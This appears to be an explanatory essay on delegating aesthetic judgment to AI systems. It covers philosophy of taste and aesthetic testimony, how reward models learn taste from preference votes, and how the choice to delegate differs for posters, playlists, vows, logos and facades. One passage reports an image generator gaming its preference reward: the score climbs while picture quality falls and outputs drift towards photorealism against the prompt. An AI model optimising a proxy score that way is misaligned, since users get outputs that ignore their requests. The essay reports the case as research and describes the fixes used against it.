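# Should AI systems exercise aesthetic judgment on people's behalf, and how to check it

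## What aesthetic judgment is, and how AI systems come to make it

An aesthetic judgment is a judgment that something is beautiful, ugly, elegant, dull or otherwise good or bad to experience, as distinct from true, safe or useful. AI systems now make many such judgments when they pick the next song, tighten a paragraph, lay out a web page, draw the front of a building or rank one design above another. Each of these is a delegation of taste, because the system makes a choice that a person would otherwise have made by taste. People have long delegated taste to editors, decorators and radio hosts, but a popular AI system may make the same kind of choice for millions of people, with the same tendencies each time.

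A bar owner might ask an AI system for a poster advertising a folk trio, Friday at eight, ten euros at the door. The owner gives these facts but doesn't say how the poster should look. Before showing the owner anything, the system has to choose a typeface, a set of colours, the amount of empty space, and a mood, which could mean deciding between a woodcut guitar and a photograph of three people in a dark room. It also has to choose which of several drafts to show first, and the owner may never notice that any of these were choices.

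Without instructions about style, AI systems make aesthetic choices in such recognisable ways that developers write instructions to counter the habit. Anthropic's *Frontend Design*, a plugin for its Claude models, steers the model away from generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients and cookie-cutter components. The prompt (the standing text instructions) behind Anthropic's tool Claude Design is more specific. According to *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, an essay that quotes it, the prompt lists gradient backgrounds, rounded boxes with a coloured left edge and some overused fonts (Inter, Roboto, Arial, Fraunces) as things to avoid. It also has the model ask before adding sections that nobody requested. The decision to avoid Inter is itself a judgment of taste, made by someone at Anthropic and not requested by the user.

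The owner could hand over all or only part of the job. The system might select from existing material, such as twelve press photographs of the trio. It might make the poster from nothing, or revise one that the owner has drafted. Or it might rank five drafts and leave the decision to the owner. A system often does more than one of these at once. For example, if it returns three drafts in a certain order, it has both made and ranked them.

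### Four things called taste

The question of whether the poster shows good taste has several answers because "taste" means several things. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Everyone On Taste* lists eight, including sensory delight, novelty, a trained sense of balance and contrast, and plain fashion, and argues that treating them as one lets people avoid thinking hard about any of them. For delegated work, fewer categories are enough, divided by the evidence that would settle the question.

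Personal liking is the simplest basis for an aesthetic judgment. If a bar owner can't stand orange, nobody can show that this is a mistake, and the way to find out is to ask. Craft quality is the part of quality that practitioners can state as rules and check, such as whether the date on a poster is legible from across the street and whether the lines of text align. A third basis is fitness to a purpose. David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), held that every work of art has an end and is more or less perfect as it suits that end. A handsome, well-set poster meant to draw people to a bar fails at its purpose if it looks like an advertisement for a funeral home.

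The remaining sense is a work's standing among informed critics, here the people who know the history of posters and can tell an original idea from a borrowed one. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* that the way people interpret art in museums developed over time through art history and art criticism, to serve social functions, and is not inborn. If so, a system that matches the critics of one decade may not match those of the next.

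A design can easily be good by one standard and bad by another. A crooked, photocopied punk flyer breaks most rules of craft but suits its concert perfectly. The owner of the bar hosting the concert may hate the flyer, and it may still hang in a design museum forty years later.

An aesthetic judgment in the full sense lies between liking and fact, because it rests on a feeling but the person making it claims to be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) explains this with Immanuel Kant's example of canary wine. If one drinker enjoys the wine and another doesn't, neither is mistaken, but someone who calls a thing beautiful thinks the opposite view is wrong. Philosophers and sociologists have explained this claim to correctness in very different ways.

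Hume held that the true standard of beauty is the joint verdict of good critics, who have strong sense, delicate feeling, practice, experience comparing many works, and freedom from prejudice. He thought no standard could settle differences of temperament or of age and country. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any point.

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Kant held that someone who calls a thing beautiful asks everyone to agree, but can't prove the claim or settle it by counting how many others agree. His example is a young poet who still believes his poem is beautiful when the public and his friends disagree, and who freely changes his mind only after practice has sharpened his own judgment. On this view, adopting someone else's verdict is not a judgment of taste, which raises a difficulty for delegating aesthetic judgment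 to anyone, including an AI system.

In *Distinction*, Pierre Bourdieu (1984) treated taste as a product of upbringing and schooling. He drew on surveys that tied preferences in literature, painting and music closely to education and, less closely, to social origin. On his account, a person's taste therefore reveals their class: "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier." His data are French and date from the 1960s and 1970s, as the sociologist Elliot Weininger notes, so the specific links between class and taste may not hold elsewhere.

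An AI system has had no upbringing. It gets its taste from records of other people's judgments, and a good deal depends on whose.

### How a model acquires a taste

AI systems first acquire aesthetic judgment from their training data. Celine Nguyen, in *Why We Like Things*, describes her education as a designer in machine-learning terms. Her pre-training (the long first stage, on a mass of examples) was years of scrolling through posters, magazines and websites, and feedback from peers and mentors came afterwards. She also cites the literary scholar Leif Weatherby's point that language models already contain judgments of taste, since they have absorbed literary criticism and people's ratings of model responses.

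Developers of image models often apply a taste before training begins, by filtering the training images. The best-documented filter is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores pictures on their looks. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, used it on a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images and kept about 1.2 billion that had English captions and scored at least 4.5. Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on those images. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings used to train the predictor and found that they came mainly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts.

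They also ran the predictor on paintings. Of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, 208 scored 6.5 or more, a common cut-off for high quality. Only one of 762 Picassos did, and none of 4,968 abstract paintings. Researchers often fine-tune generators (train them further, on a smaller set) with images above that cut-off. A model fine-tuned only on those images will get many pictures in Cortès's style and hardly any abstract ones. Developers now disclose little about their data, so outsiders cannot tell how much current systems still depend on this filter.

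A developer who dislikes a scorer's biases can build another scorer, but it will have biases of its own. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) gives examples in which the LAION predictor overrates anime and casual snapshots, while two newer scorers, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, favour black-and-white photographs. The evidence is a small set of sample images, far fewer than the 330,000 artworks that Taylor and colleagues scored. The ERNIE team responded by fine-tuning ArtiMuse on images that its own annotators had rated, so the new scorer largely reflects those annotators' taste.

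After collecting training data, developers gather preference data by showing people two outputs for the same request and asking which is better. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early example of the method, people watched two short clips of a system's behaviour and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers excluded only the incomparable pairs from the data. Excluding them loses little when the clips show a simulated robot, but "I can't compare these" may be the most honest answer when someone is asked to choose between a woodcut and a photograph.

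A reward model then turns the comparisons into scores, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out as follows. Each item has a hidden strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the item's score, gives

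$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73, and so do scores of 12 and 11. A gap of 2 gives 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Similarly, the difference in Elo points between two chess players predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the votes. Each vote carries a penalty of $\log(1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})})$, which is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen poster one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. After training on enough votes, the model can score posters that nobody has voted on, which gives it something like a taste.

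Finally, developers use the scores to change the system that makes the posters. It produces many drafts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, describe a recent case in detail. They trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of competing models blind, and used it to tune two image generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4. When they optimized FLUX.2-dev for the preference score alone, the score kept climbing while the quality of the pictures levelled off and then fell. They also saw a drift towards photorealism, even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. (Reward models for images may also mark down a deliberately ugly picture that the user requested, according to earlier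 work that *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) cites.)

The researchers stopped relying on the preference score alone. They now use a list of yes-or-no questions to check whether the picture contains what the prompt asked for. A detector also compares each picture with what the untuned model would have drawn, and if the picture has moved towards photorealism contrary to the prompt, it loses any credit from the preference score. A further check penalises unwanted additions, but only when the prompt is strict, meaning that it leaves little freedom. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style, for example, leaves room for a woman or some flowers. Judging whether a prompt is strict is itself difficult. When two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand, they agreed with the automatic classifier 89.5% of the time.

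With these additions, FLUX.2-dev gained 69 points on Arena's public ranking. On the chess rating scale, that means winning about 60 of every 100 comparisons with the earlier version. The votes used to measure the gain and those used to train the reward model both came from Arena, so the result reflects the taste of Arena's users and may not apply to other people.

### Sixty people for one poster, forty for the other

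A 60–40 lead is a solid improvement by current standards, but 40 of every 100 comparisons still went the other way. Suppose 100 people compare poster A, which is loud and hand-lettered, with poster B, a quiet photograph, and 60 prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score gap of 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40. A system that simply maximizes the score shows A to everyone, including the 40 who prefer B.

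Developers usually restrain training so that the system stays close to its starting point. In the standard method, described in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a number called β sets how hard training pushes against this restraint. Training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{\beta \times 0.41}$. If the odds start even, the system will produce A 60% of the time when β is 1, 88% when β is 5, and 98% when β is 10.

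The gentle setting does little to help the minority, because the system assigns A and B without information about who prefers which. On average, 52 of the 100 people would get the poster they prefer, compared with 60 if everyone got A. To do better than 60, the system needs some information about each person.

How bad this is depends on why the forty votes went against A. All 100 people may waver, each picking A six times in ten, in which case A is a sensible choice for everybody. Or sixty people may firmly like loud posters and forty firmly like quiet ones, in which case the forty would never get their way, even over ten concerts. The vote totals and the fitted score are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the usual method assumes the first case, treating voters as interchangeable and their disagreement as noise around one true answer. Many developers also replace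 each comparison with its majority winner before training, which discards the forty votes. Asking the same people twice would help tell the cases apart. In Hume's terms, it would help show whether the forty had made a slip or merely had a different, blameless temperament.

With three or more posters, the arithmetic can also favour one that nobody much minds. Halpern and colleagues show that under ideal conditions (unlimited votes, and a model free to give each output any score), Bradley-Terry training ranks items by their average share of the vote against the alternatives. This is the Borda count, a voting rule long criticised for rewarding the bland over the distinctive. Suppose there is a third poster, C, which is a stock template. The sixty people who prefer A rank B second and C last, and the forty who prefer B rank C second and A last. A takes 60% of the vote against either rival. B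 takes only 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the quiet photograph (B) gets the highest score although most people prefer the loud poster (A). Without the template, A wins 60 to 40.

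## Deciding whether to hand over a judgment of taste

Suppose the bar owner never looks at the three posters, but believes the system's report that B, the quiet photograph, is the most beautiful and sends it to the printer. Sending it seems fine, if a little careless, but believing the report is stranger. Anyone can believe on a neighbour's word that the pharmacy closes at six, but it is odd to call a poster beautiful and then admit to never having seen it.

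Philosophers discuss this oddity under the name "aesthetic testimony". Their examples are mostly paintings and films, and the advisers in them are human. The dispute is still useful for thinking about AI systems because it separates believing that something is beautiful from choosing what to do about it, and a person can hand over one without the other.

### Taking someone's word for it

The dispute is about whether people may form an aesthetic belief from an adviser's verdict alone, without reasons or a description. Pessimists hold that nobody may, while optimists hold that it can be legitimate if the adviser is honest and competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), the first pessimist appears to have been Kant, who denied that a verdict taken from someone else is a judgment of taste.

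Richard Wollheim gave the view its best-known modern form in 1980 with the acquaintance principle. It holds that judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object, and that one person can't pass them on to another except within very narrow limits. Taken literally, this is too strict, since a good photograph of a painting is often enough to judge it by. An owner who looks at the drafts on a phone has probably seen enough to judge them too.

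Robert Hopkins (2011) argues in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony* that denying that testimony can carry aesthetic knowledge is a weak defence of the principle. If there is no aesthetic knowledge to pass on, it's hard to see why people should look for themselves. If critics disagree too much to be reliable, the same disagreement should reduce a person's confidence in their own judgment. And if a friend has called forty films excellent and was right about nearly all of them, ordinary induction supports trusting the friend's word on the forty-first.

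Hopkins thinks pessimists would do better to grant that another person's word can give people knowledge, and say that a further rule forbids them to use it. He finds the same pattern among experts, which makes the position less peculiar than it sounds. A chemist may think a colleague is the better judge of some question, accept that the colleague's word would give her knowledge, and still feel that she ought to work out the answer herself because that is her job.

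The rule in question could be the acquaintance principle, but Hopkins also considers a rule he calls the Requirement, under which a person must grasp what makes the thing beautiful, such as the shape and colour of a pot. If some general law of beauty were true, a person could reason from it to the beauty of a pot they had never seen, which would satisfy the Requirement but not the acquaintance principle. The difference matters for AI systems because they readily produce reasons. A system might explain that the photograph works because one lamp lights all three faces. The explanation may help the owner grasp why it works, but under the acquaintance principle the owner still has to look at the photograph.

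People choose films on a friend's word all the time, which seems to refute any such rule. Hopkins replies that the rule lapses when a person can neither settle the question nor leave it open, as when someone has to choose a film but can't watch them all first. The rule applies again after the film, so a viewer who is still undecided about it must not use the friend's praise to settle the matter. Hopkins admits that a determined optimist will not share this intuition.

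Jon Robson, the most persistent of the optimists, starts *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* from the common belief that a work's lasting reputation is good evidence of its quality. People think they know that Homer is a great poet partly because critics have said so for many centuries. What critics have said is testimony, so anyone who trusts the test of time has already given up strict pessimism. The argument works well for Homer but helps the bar owner less, because a poster that a system generated this morning has no reputation to consult.

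Robson has a separate explanation for why it sounds wrong to praise a poster one hasn't seen. In *Norms of Belief and Norms of Assertion in Aesthetics* (2015), he argues that the speaker presents someone else's aesthetic labour as their own, much as a forger does. On this view, the assertion is at fault, but the belief may be acceptable. Robson also defends optimism in his book *Aesthetic Testimony*. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notice, he argues that aesthetic beliefs only have to meet the standard for beliefs in general, such as truth or knowledge, so there is no special aesthetic rule. The reviewer is unconvinced, because one kind of belief could have to meet extra conditions as well.

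Other philosophers think the problem lies with the advisers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Aaron Meskin's view that aesthetic advice is often unreliable because people are snobbish or lack the education to judge. An AI system has no social standing to protect, though it learned from people who did. Wallbank's worry is harder to answer. When an adviser praises things that I also find beautiful, I learn that we have similar taste, but not that either of us has good taste.

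The dispute rests heavily on intuitions about cases, which may be less reliable than they seem. The encyclopedia cites experiments by Andow suggesting that ordinary people are more sceptical than philosophers about testimony of every kind. On delegation, though, the two sides are closer than their names suggest, because both accept that people may act on aesthetic advice at least some of the time.

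*The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony* (Nguyen, 2017), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (not the designer Celine Nguyen), is about when people may hand over a judgment of taste. Nguyen imagines a wealthy collector who studies a Turner for a long time and sees nothing in it, but hangs it in his bedroom for life because the experts agree that it is beautiful. This is ridiculous, but the head of a small museum who also sees nothing in the Turner and hangs it for visitors on the same advice is acting sensibly.

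Nguyen's explanation is that experts can say whether a painting deserves to be found beautiful but not whether a particular person will find it so. The bedroom is for the collector's own experience and the museum is for other people's. He concedes that some of the intuitions behind this account are delicate and that not every reader will share them. The contrast between the bedroom and the museum holds even if his explanation is wrong, and it counts against a rule that people should always or never act on an AI system's taste.

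### Why people want to judge for themselves

Hopkins leaves open why a rule against deferring would bind anyone. Nguyen's answer in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement* is the most useful one for delegation because it also predicts where the rule should not apply.

Nguyen begins with a conflict in how people treat aesthetic judgments. They argue about films, watch them again and point out details to each other, as if there were something to get right. But anyone who only wanted to be right would defer to the experts, and people refuse to. Some philosophers conclude that aesthetic judgments merely express feelings. Nguyen still holds that they can be correct or incorrect, and looks for another reason to refuse to defer.

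He then shows that first-hand experience isn't enough. Brandon follows an audio tour through every museum. He looks at each painting, finds each detail the tour mentions, and accepts a verdict only when he can see the quality in question. He satisfies the acquaintance principle, but something is still missing because he never decides where to look or what to make of what he sees. Kate has the opposite fault. She calls films boring before seeing them, judging by the studio's earlier work. Some of her claims are unfounded, but she thinks hard about the films she does see, and her aesthetic life is much better than Brandon's.

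Brandon lacks direct autonomy, which means grasping the reasons for the judgment itself. People expect it in the appreciation of art. A patient who takes pills on a doctor's word needs good reasons to trust the doctor but doesn't need to understand the pharmacology. Nguyen calls this indirect autonomy, and nobody could manage in science if more were required.

Nguyen explains the difference by comparing appreciation to games. He and his spouse both try to win when they play board games, but neither reads strategy guides in private, because a lopsided match would be dull. They adopt the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. He argues that people likewise aim at a correct judgment of art because that aim makes them look closely, and the looking is what they value. On this view, someone who adopts an expert's verdict misses the valuable part, like someone who takes a taxi to the finish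 line of a marathon.

This account also explains why advice can justify doubting your own judgment of taste but not adopting the adviser's. If a musical friend insists that an album you find dull is revolutionary, you have a reason to hear it again, but not to announce that it is brilliant, because deferring to your friend would cut your listening short.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out gaps in the argument. It says that a person who accepts a verdict can still go and look afterwards, that a timid beginner may need the verdict to start, and that if long engagement is what matters, autonomy looks valuable only as a means to it. These points count against a ban on advice, which Nguyen doesn't propose. He objects to ending an argument about the film *Paprika* by citing the 83% of critics who liked it, but not to reading those critics and watching the film again with their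 remarks in mind.

A person can use the same AI system to replace their own looking or to prompt it. The owner who asks which of twelve photographs is best and takes the answer stops looking at them, whereas asking what to compare between two of them gives the owner a reason to continue. But someone who asks the system what to notice every time always depends on it to direct their attention.

Nguyen also limits the argument to appreciation and exempts art history, where the historian wants correct results and sometimes ought to defer. Much delegated work is even further from appreciation. Someone with a budget presentation at nine needs legible figures and a decent-looking slide, and would lose nothing by not searching for a typeface themselves.

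However, the argument also applies to some kinds of making, as well as to looking. Nguyen lists exercise and education among the activities that people value for the process. A student who lays out a poster to learn layout gets little from having a system do it, even if the poster comes out better. The same goes for an amateur photographer who enjoys sorting the summer's pictures. A system asked to pick the best ten pictures can't tell from the request alone whether the person would have enjoyed choosing them.

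### What people trust a curator for

Most people rely on others' taste every day without feeling that they have skipped something they should have done themselves. They look at paintings a curator has hung, read books an editor has cut, and live in rooms an architect has proportioned. *Trust and Sincerity in Art* (Nguyen, 2021) asks what this trust consists of, and its answer lets us check which parts of that trust could carry over to an AI system.

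He adopts Katherine Hawley's definition of trust, which is believing that someone has a commitment to do something and relying on them to meet it. Mere reliance involves no commitment. If a shelf collapses, its owner is disappointed in the shelf, but may reasonably blame Ikea if Ikea had implied that it would bear the load. People can take on commitments without stating them, for example by becoming a curator or a restaurant critic, so readers would feel betrayed by a critic who recommended restaurants because of their owners' politics.

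Nguyen separates three things people trust each other for in aesthetic life. Competence means producing good results. Sincerity means acting for aesthetic reasons rather than for money or status. Steadfastness means sticking to a particular style, as a bluegrass band might promise to do. He thinks contemporary audiences care most about sincerity and forgive an ambitious failure more readily than a sellout, though he suspects pop listeners mostly want competence.

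Competence is the easiest of these for an AI system to show, because it can build a track record quickly and users can test it with little effort. Hopkins's induction from past successes works as well for a machine as for a friend, but Wallbank's worry also applies. Forty good song choices show that a system matches one listener's taste, which is enough for making a playlist but wouldn't qualify it to buy art for a museum. A track record also applies only to one version of a system doing one kind of job. When the developer replaces the model, the system's taste may change while its name stays the same, which makes steadfastness hard to count on too.

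Sincerity is a harder case. Nguyen's example of a sellout is an artist who makes every decision from focus-group data about what sells in upscale New York galleries, and an image generator tuned to win votes looks rather like that artist. But Nguyen also allows for a weaker kind of sincerity. A museum director with no feeling for Rococo painting may buy it on the advice of specialists, and she is still acting for aesthetic reasons, although the reasons come from them.

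Whether a system resembles the artist or the director depends on its training data. When people compare two pictures and vote for the better one, their votes are at least judgments about the pictures. Records of what people clicked on or bought may reflect price, habit or a good position on the page. A company can make a commitment, for instance by promising not to sell places in a ranking, but neither kind of data gives the system one. As in the Ikea case, a user relies on the system and has grounds to trust or distrust the firm that runs it.

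A person or company also has to be answerable for the choice. A client can ask a decorator why the hall is green, refuse to pay, and warn the neighbours. An AI system will explain the choice too, but its explanation may not describe what produced the choice, and it loses no income or reputation if the green was a mistake. A professional who uses the system and signs the work can take responsibility, as can a company that accepts complaints and pays for errors.

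A distinctive personal taste matters less often than one might expect. The poet Elizabeth Bishop trusted Marianne Moore's advice because Moore seemed unable to write like anyone else, and people want similar individuality from a novelist or a friend who recommends books. Nguyen observes that they want nearly the reverse from curators and interior decorators, whom they expect to play down their personal sensibility and choose what others will also find good. A system that makes logos is in the decorator's position, so its habit of using purple gradients is a nuisance to its clients.

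### The case for handing it over

For the bar owner, the realistic alternative to a system's poster is one the owner makes in a word processor, because a folk night at ten euros a head may not cover a designer's fee. Any fair assessment has to compare the system's poster with that one, and the system's will often be better made. The same holds for a tenants' association with a newsletter or a student with a first portfolio. People with money have always been able to pay for someone else's taste, and a cheap system extends this to people who have neither the money nor the training. They can also ask it at any hour why their own draft looks crowded.

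According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Errol Lord and Madeleine Ransom both think that deferring can stunt a person's taste, but accept that it helps complete novices get started.

Delegation also spares people choices they don't care about. A single poster requires decisions about margins, line spacing and the exact grey of the small print. The owner can't investigate them all and can't leave them open either, because a printed poster has to have some margin. Hopkins suspends his rule against deferring under those conditions, so even a pessimist can accept the system's margins.

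Handing over a judgment of taste can also help people who know that their taste has gaps. Nguyen describes how listeners use their own preferences to choose which experts to trust. Someone raised on European classical music may trust only other classical listeners, hear hip hop as noise, and never meet anyone whose recommendation would persuade them to try it again. An AI system trained on criticism from many traditions could provide that recommendation. But it could equally make the gap permanent if its developer has tuned it to supply more of what the listener already likes.

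Nguyen tells a story about himself that counts against all this. He used to be content with frozen dinners and fast food. Then he took a trip with a friend who knew about food, and when he came home, burgers no longer appealed to him. He enjoyed fewer of the meals available to him, but he still thinks his life had improved. His earlier indifference was real, but he hadn't yet tried the alternative. A person who hands over every choice they don't care about may never find out which ones they would have cared about.

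The story supports keeping a few choices that one could easily give away, and being slower to delegate when someone is young or still learning a craft. It doesn't show that everyone should space their own letters, since nobody has time to cultivate taste in everything and a life spent comparing greys would be a poor one.

### Five questions

These arguments depend on facts about the job at hand, and five questions bring most of them out.

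Whether to hand over a judgment of taste depends partly on whether the person values the choosing itself, a consideration that comes from the comparison with games. If they would be sorry to have missed the process, a better result doesn't make up for it. The obvious way to find out is to ask them, and their answer may change from one evening to the next.

Whether to hand over a judgment of taste depends partly on who has to live with the result, as the two Turners show. If only one person will see something, what matters is whether that person likes it, and a system should try to predict that. If it is public, the decision-maker's own taste matters less and other people's judgment matters more. Advice is then more appropriate, but someone has to decide whose advice to take.

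Whether to hand over a judgment of taste depends partly on how easily someone can reverse it. A track record is always incomplete evidence, and when mistakes are easy to reverse, the owner can run a trial instead. Otherwise, the owner needs better evidence in advance and a person who is accountable for the outcome.

Whether to hand over a judgment of taste depends partly on whether it is meant to express a person. In *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Authenticity*, Bräuer argues that deferring to others' taste seems wrong because people hold an ideal of aesthetic authenticity. They think that they can and should discover their true aesthetic self and live up to it. He rejects the alternative view that deferring is wrong because it brings no understanding. In his counterexample, Sally happens to hear Beethoven's *Eroica* on the radio and can't explain why it is great, but nobody minds when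 she calls it great, because the response is hers. Bräuer doesn't claim that the ideal survives scrutiny. For a practical decision, it may be enough that the audience holds it, since they will feel cheated if someone else's taste is presented under a person's name.

How many people get the same adviser is a question mainly for developers and public bodies, because users of a popular system can't see from their own results what it gives everyone else, and they can't change that on their own. The question also matters to a user who wants to stand out.

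The table gives typical answers for four jobs.

| | Playlist for one listener | Wedding vows | Shop logo | Housing facade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the choosing valued? | By some listeners | Usually | Seldom | By the architect, sometimes by residents |
| Who lives with the result? | The listener | The couple | The owner, the customers, the street | Residents and passers-by |
| How easily can someone reverse it? | With one tap | Not at all, once spoken | For the price of new signs | Hardly, for decades |
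| Does it express a person? | A little | Yes | If the owner wants it to | Seldom one person, sometimes a place |
| How many share the adviser? | Perhaps millions | Many couples | Many shops, some of them nearby | Possibly many developers |

### A playlist and a pair of vows

Choosing a playlist looks like the easiest judgment of taste to hand over. The listener is the only person affected, knows at once whether they want to hear a song, and can skip it. The system only has to match this listener's taste, so it doesn't need to be an authority on music. Someone who wants music to cook by can let the system choose all of it.

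The answers conflict once the habit has lasted a few years. A listener can easily skip a song, but the effect of years of agreeable songs on their taste is harder to undo. Nguyen counts the long-term malformation of taste among the risks of trusting someone aesthetically. The same person may also answer the first question differently on different days, because they enjoy hunting for records on Sunday and want quiet background music on Monday. They could sensibly leave Monday's music to the system and choose Sunday's themselves. The system could still help on Sunday by suggesting an album they will probably dislike at first and giving them a reason to persist.

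Making a playlist for somebody else is different from making one for yourself. Nguyen mentions a friend who promises a mixtape to lift him out of a depression. The friend has promised to pay attention to Nguyen's particular needs. If the friend types one line into a system and sends whatever comes back, that may break the promise even if the songs are perfect.

The answers for wedding vows are nearly the opposite of those for the playlist. Vows express the person speaking, they can't be redone, and many people would count the struggle to find the words as part of the point. The partner takes the words as evidence of what the speaker noticed and cared about. If a system chose them, the speaker has presented another's labour as their own, as Robson describes. Good writing makes this worse, because a perceptive line suggests that the speaker noticed what it describes.

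Vows don't have to be original. Couples have married for centuries with words from a prayer book, and nobody feels deceived, because everyone in the room knows where the words come from. Whether using an AI system for vows is deceptive therefore depends largely on openness. A couple who agree to use a system, and tell each other when they do, are more like a couple using a prayer book than like a forger.

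Some people have plenty to say in their wedding vows but can't write well, or are marrying in a second language. Refusing to help them would leave them with worse vows and probably benefit no one. The system can ask questions, such as "When did you first want to tell her something before anyone else?", and leave the answers in the speaker's own words. It can also correct the grammar and flag sentences that guests won't follow. Even light editing can weaken a writer's voice, so the speaker should check the final version. A clumsy phrase should stay if it is the one the partner would recognise.

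### A shop logo and a housing facade

The shop logo is the strongest case for delegation, judged by the time saved and the money at risk. Few owners want to spend a month on letterforms, and much of a logo's quality is a matter of craft, such as whether it is legible on a van or in one colour on a receipt. A mistake means paying for new signs, which would hurt a small business but not ruin it.

The problem comes from the last question in the table, about how many people share an adviser. A logo exists partly to tell one shop from another. If three bakeries in the same street ask the same system for something warm and modern, each may get a good logo, but the three may be too similar to tell the shops apart. Sharing an adviser is usually a worry about culture at large, but here it makes the logo less useful to the owner who is paying for it. The owner can partly avoid this by giving the system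 photographs of the neighbouring shopfronts and asking for many different candidates. Choosing among them is a small enough job for the owner to do without the system.

It is harder to decide how much the owner's taste should count. Suppose customers consistently prefer a design the owner doesn't care for. Because the logo hangs in public, it is reasonable to defer to the customers, as the museum director did over the Turner. But the owner will also see it every morning for years. The owner can follow the customers if the shop has a name like Fresh Bread, but should have a veto if it has a name like Marta's, because the logo then also represents the owner personally.

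With a housing facade, almost every answer calls for care, but the same answers are also reasons to seek advice. Residents and passers-by will live with the building for decades, and most of them had no part in the choice. A developer who picks a facade because he personally likes it is treating a public choice as a private one. He should defer to somebody, but it is hard to decide to whom, because trained architects may admire a front that the residents find bleak, and a system's ranking may represent neither group. The LAION predictor rated Paris streets far above Picassos, which shows how narrow the taste behind an apparently neutral score can be.

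Cost, however, can be a reason to use a system. On a tight budget, the alternative to a system's facade may be a standard one that the builder has used on the last six sites, with no architect involved. A system could produce thirty facades for the same budget and floor plan, and show each one at street level in the rain. Residents would then have more to choose from than usual. This would be a gain even by Nguyen's standard, because people would start looking at the building before it exists.

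The system can't answer for the result. If residents hate the facade, they need a person who can explain the decision and who had reason to take care because their name was on it. So the case for using a system to generate and illustrate facades is much stronger than the case for letting it choose one. The choice should stay with a named architect or a public body that has heard from the people who will live there. If one system advises many developers, a planning authority also has to look at all their plans together, since each developer sees only their own site.

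## Writing down what the system should do about taste

Someone who hands over a judgment of taste has to tell the system what would count as a good result. If they only say "Make it look nice", the system will fall back on whatever its training favoured. A specification, which is a written statement of how a system should behave, can settle the matter in advance. A developer may write one for millions of users, a design studio may write one for its staff, and a single user can write three lines at the start of a conversation. Each of them has to decide whose judgment the system should try to match. It could match the judgment of people in general, the person asking, that person as shown by their past choices, or experts. The system could also leave the question open and offer a range of results.

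### Five standards

"Choose what most of the people who will see this would prefer" is an instruction to follow average preference. It suits a hotel chain buying pictures for two hundred bedrooms, because guests stay a night or two, nobody can ask them beforehand, and few will mind a pleasant landscape. The instruction has to specify which people, because otherwise "most people" will mean most of those whose votes were collected.

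The same instruction fails for a picture that someone will live with. In *Made by and for humans?*, a book chapter on AI and aesthetics, Arielli (2024) accepts that people might generally consider a sunset more beautiful than a trashcan, but warns that relying on such averages risks "artificial kitsch", which pleases at first and later becomes dull. A rater who compares two pictures for five seconds doesn't look long enough to get bored. Arielli adds that people may call the same photograph beautiful or kitsch partly to set themselves apart from other social groups, so a system also has to know who will be looking.

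A specification can instead tell the system to do what the person asked and change nothing else. This works for a novelist who tells an editing system to correct her spelling and leave her comma splices alone. Her decision stands even if most readers and editors would prefer full stops.

A request is a poor guide when the person doesn't yet have a clear idea of what they want. Arielli uses two terms from rhetoric to distinguish describing an image that already exists (ekphrasis) from using words to call up one that doesn't (hypotyposis). Professional illustrators often have a picture in mind and correct the system until the output matches it. Someone who types "a cosy logo for a bakery" has no such picture, so the system has to supply much of it, and thousands of logos would satisfy the request. Arielli thinks it naive to suppose that an architect's clients know what they want either, because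 a good designer influences what they come to want. The system should therefore treat the first request as a starting point and accept sketches and reference pictures when people can't describe what they want in words.

The instruction "Choose what this person has chosen before" makes past taste the standard. This suits a wedding photographer who has edited thirty weddings in the same muted colours and wants the next one to match, and the couple probably booked her for that look. The instruction fails when the occasion changes, since someone who ordered a black-and-white card for a funeral may not want one for a child's birthday. It also fails when the person changes, as in Arielli's example of someone who likes ornament and later finds the same decorations overwhelming. A record of past choices also covers only what was on offer, so if a system has shown someone only muted colours, the record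 can't show whether they like neon. Arielli calls the likely result an aesthetic echo chamber.

Expert standards suit work whose effects people feel but can't easily diagnose. "Set this as an experienced book designer would" is a good instruction for a 400-page history, because readers will tire if the lines are too long but may not know why. Expert standards would be a bad way to choose music for a wedding party, because the guests have come to dance and experts may value music that few of them enjoy. Arielli mentions Arnold Schoenberg, whose twelve-tone music appeals to a minority of well-trained listeners. Whoever writes the instruction also has to specify which experts, since a sign painter and a typographer may dislike each other's favourites, and designers often disagree even within one trade.

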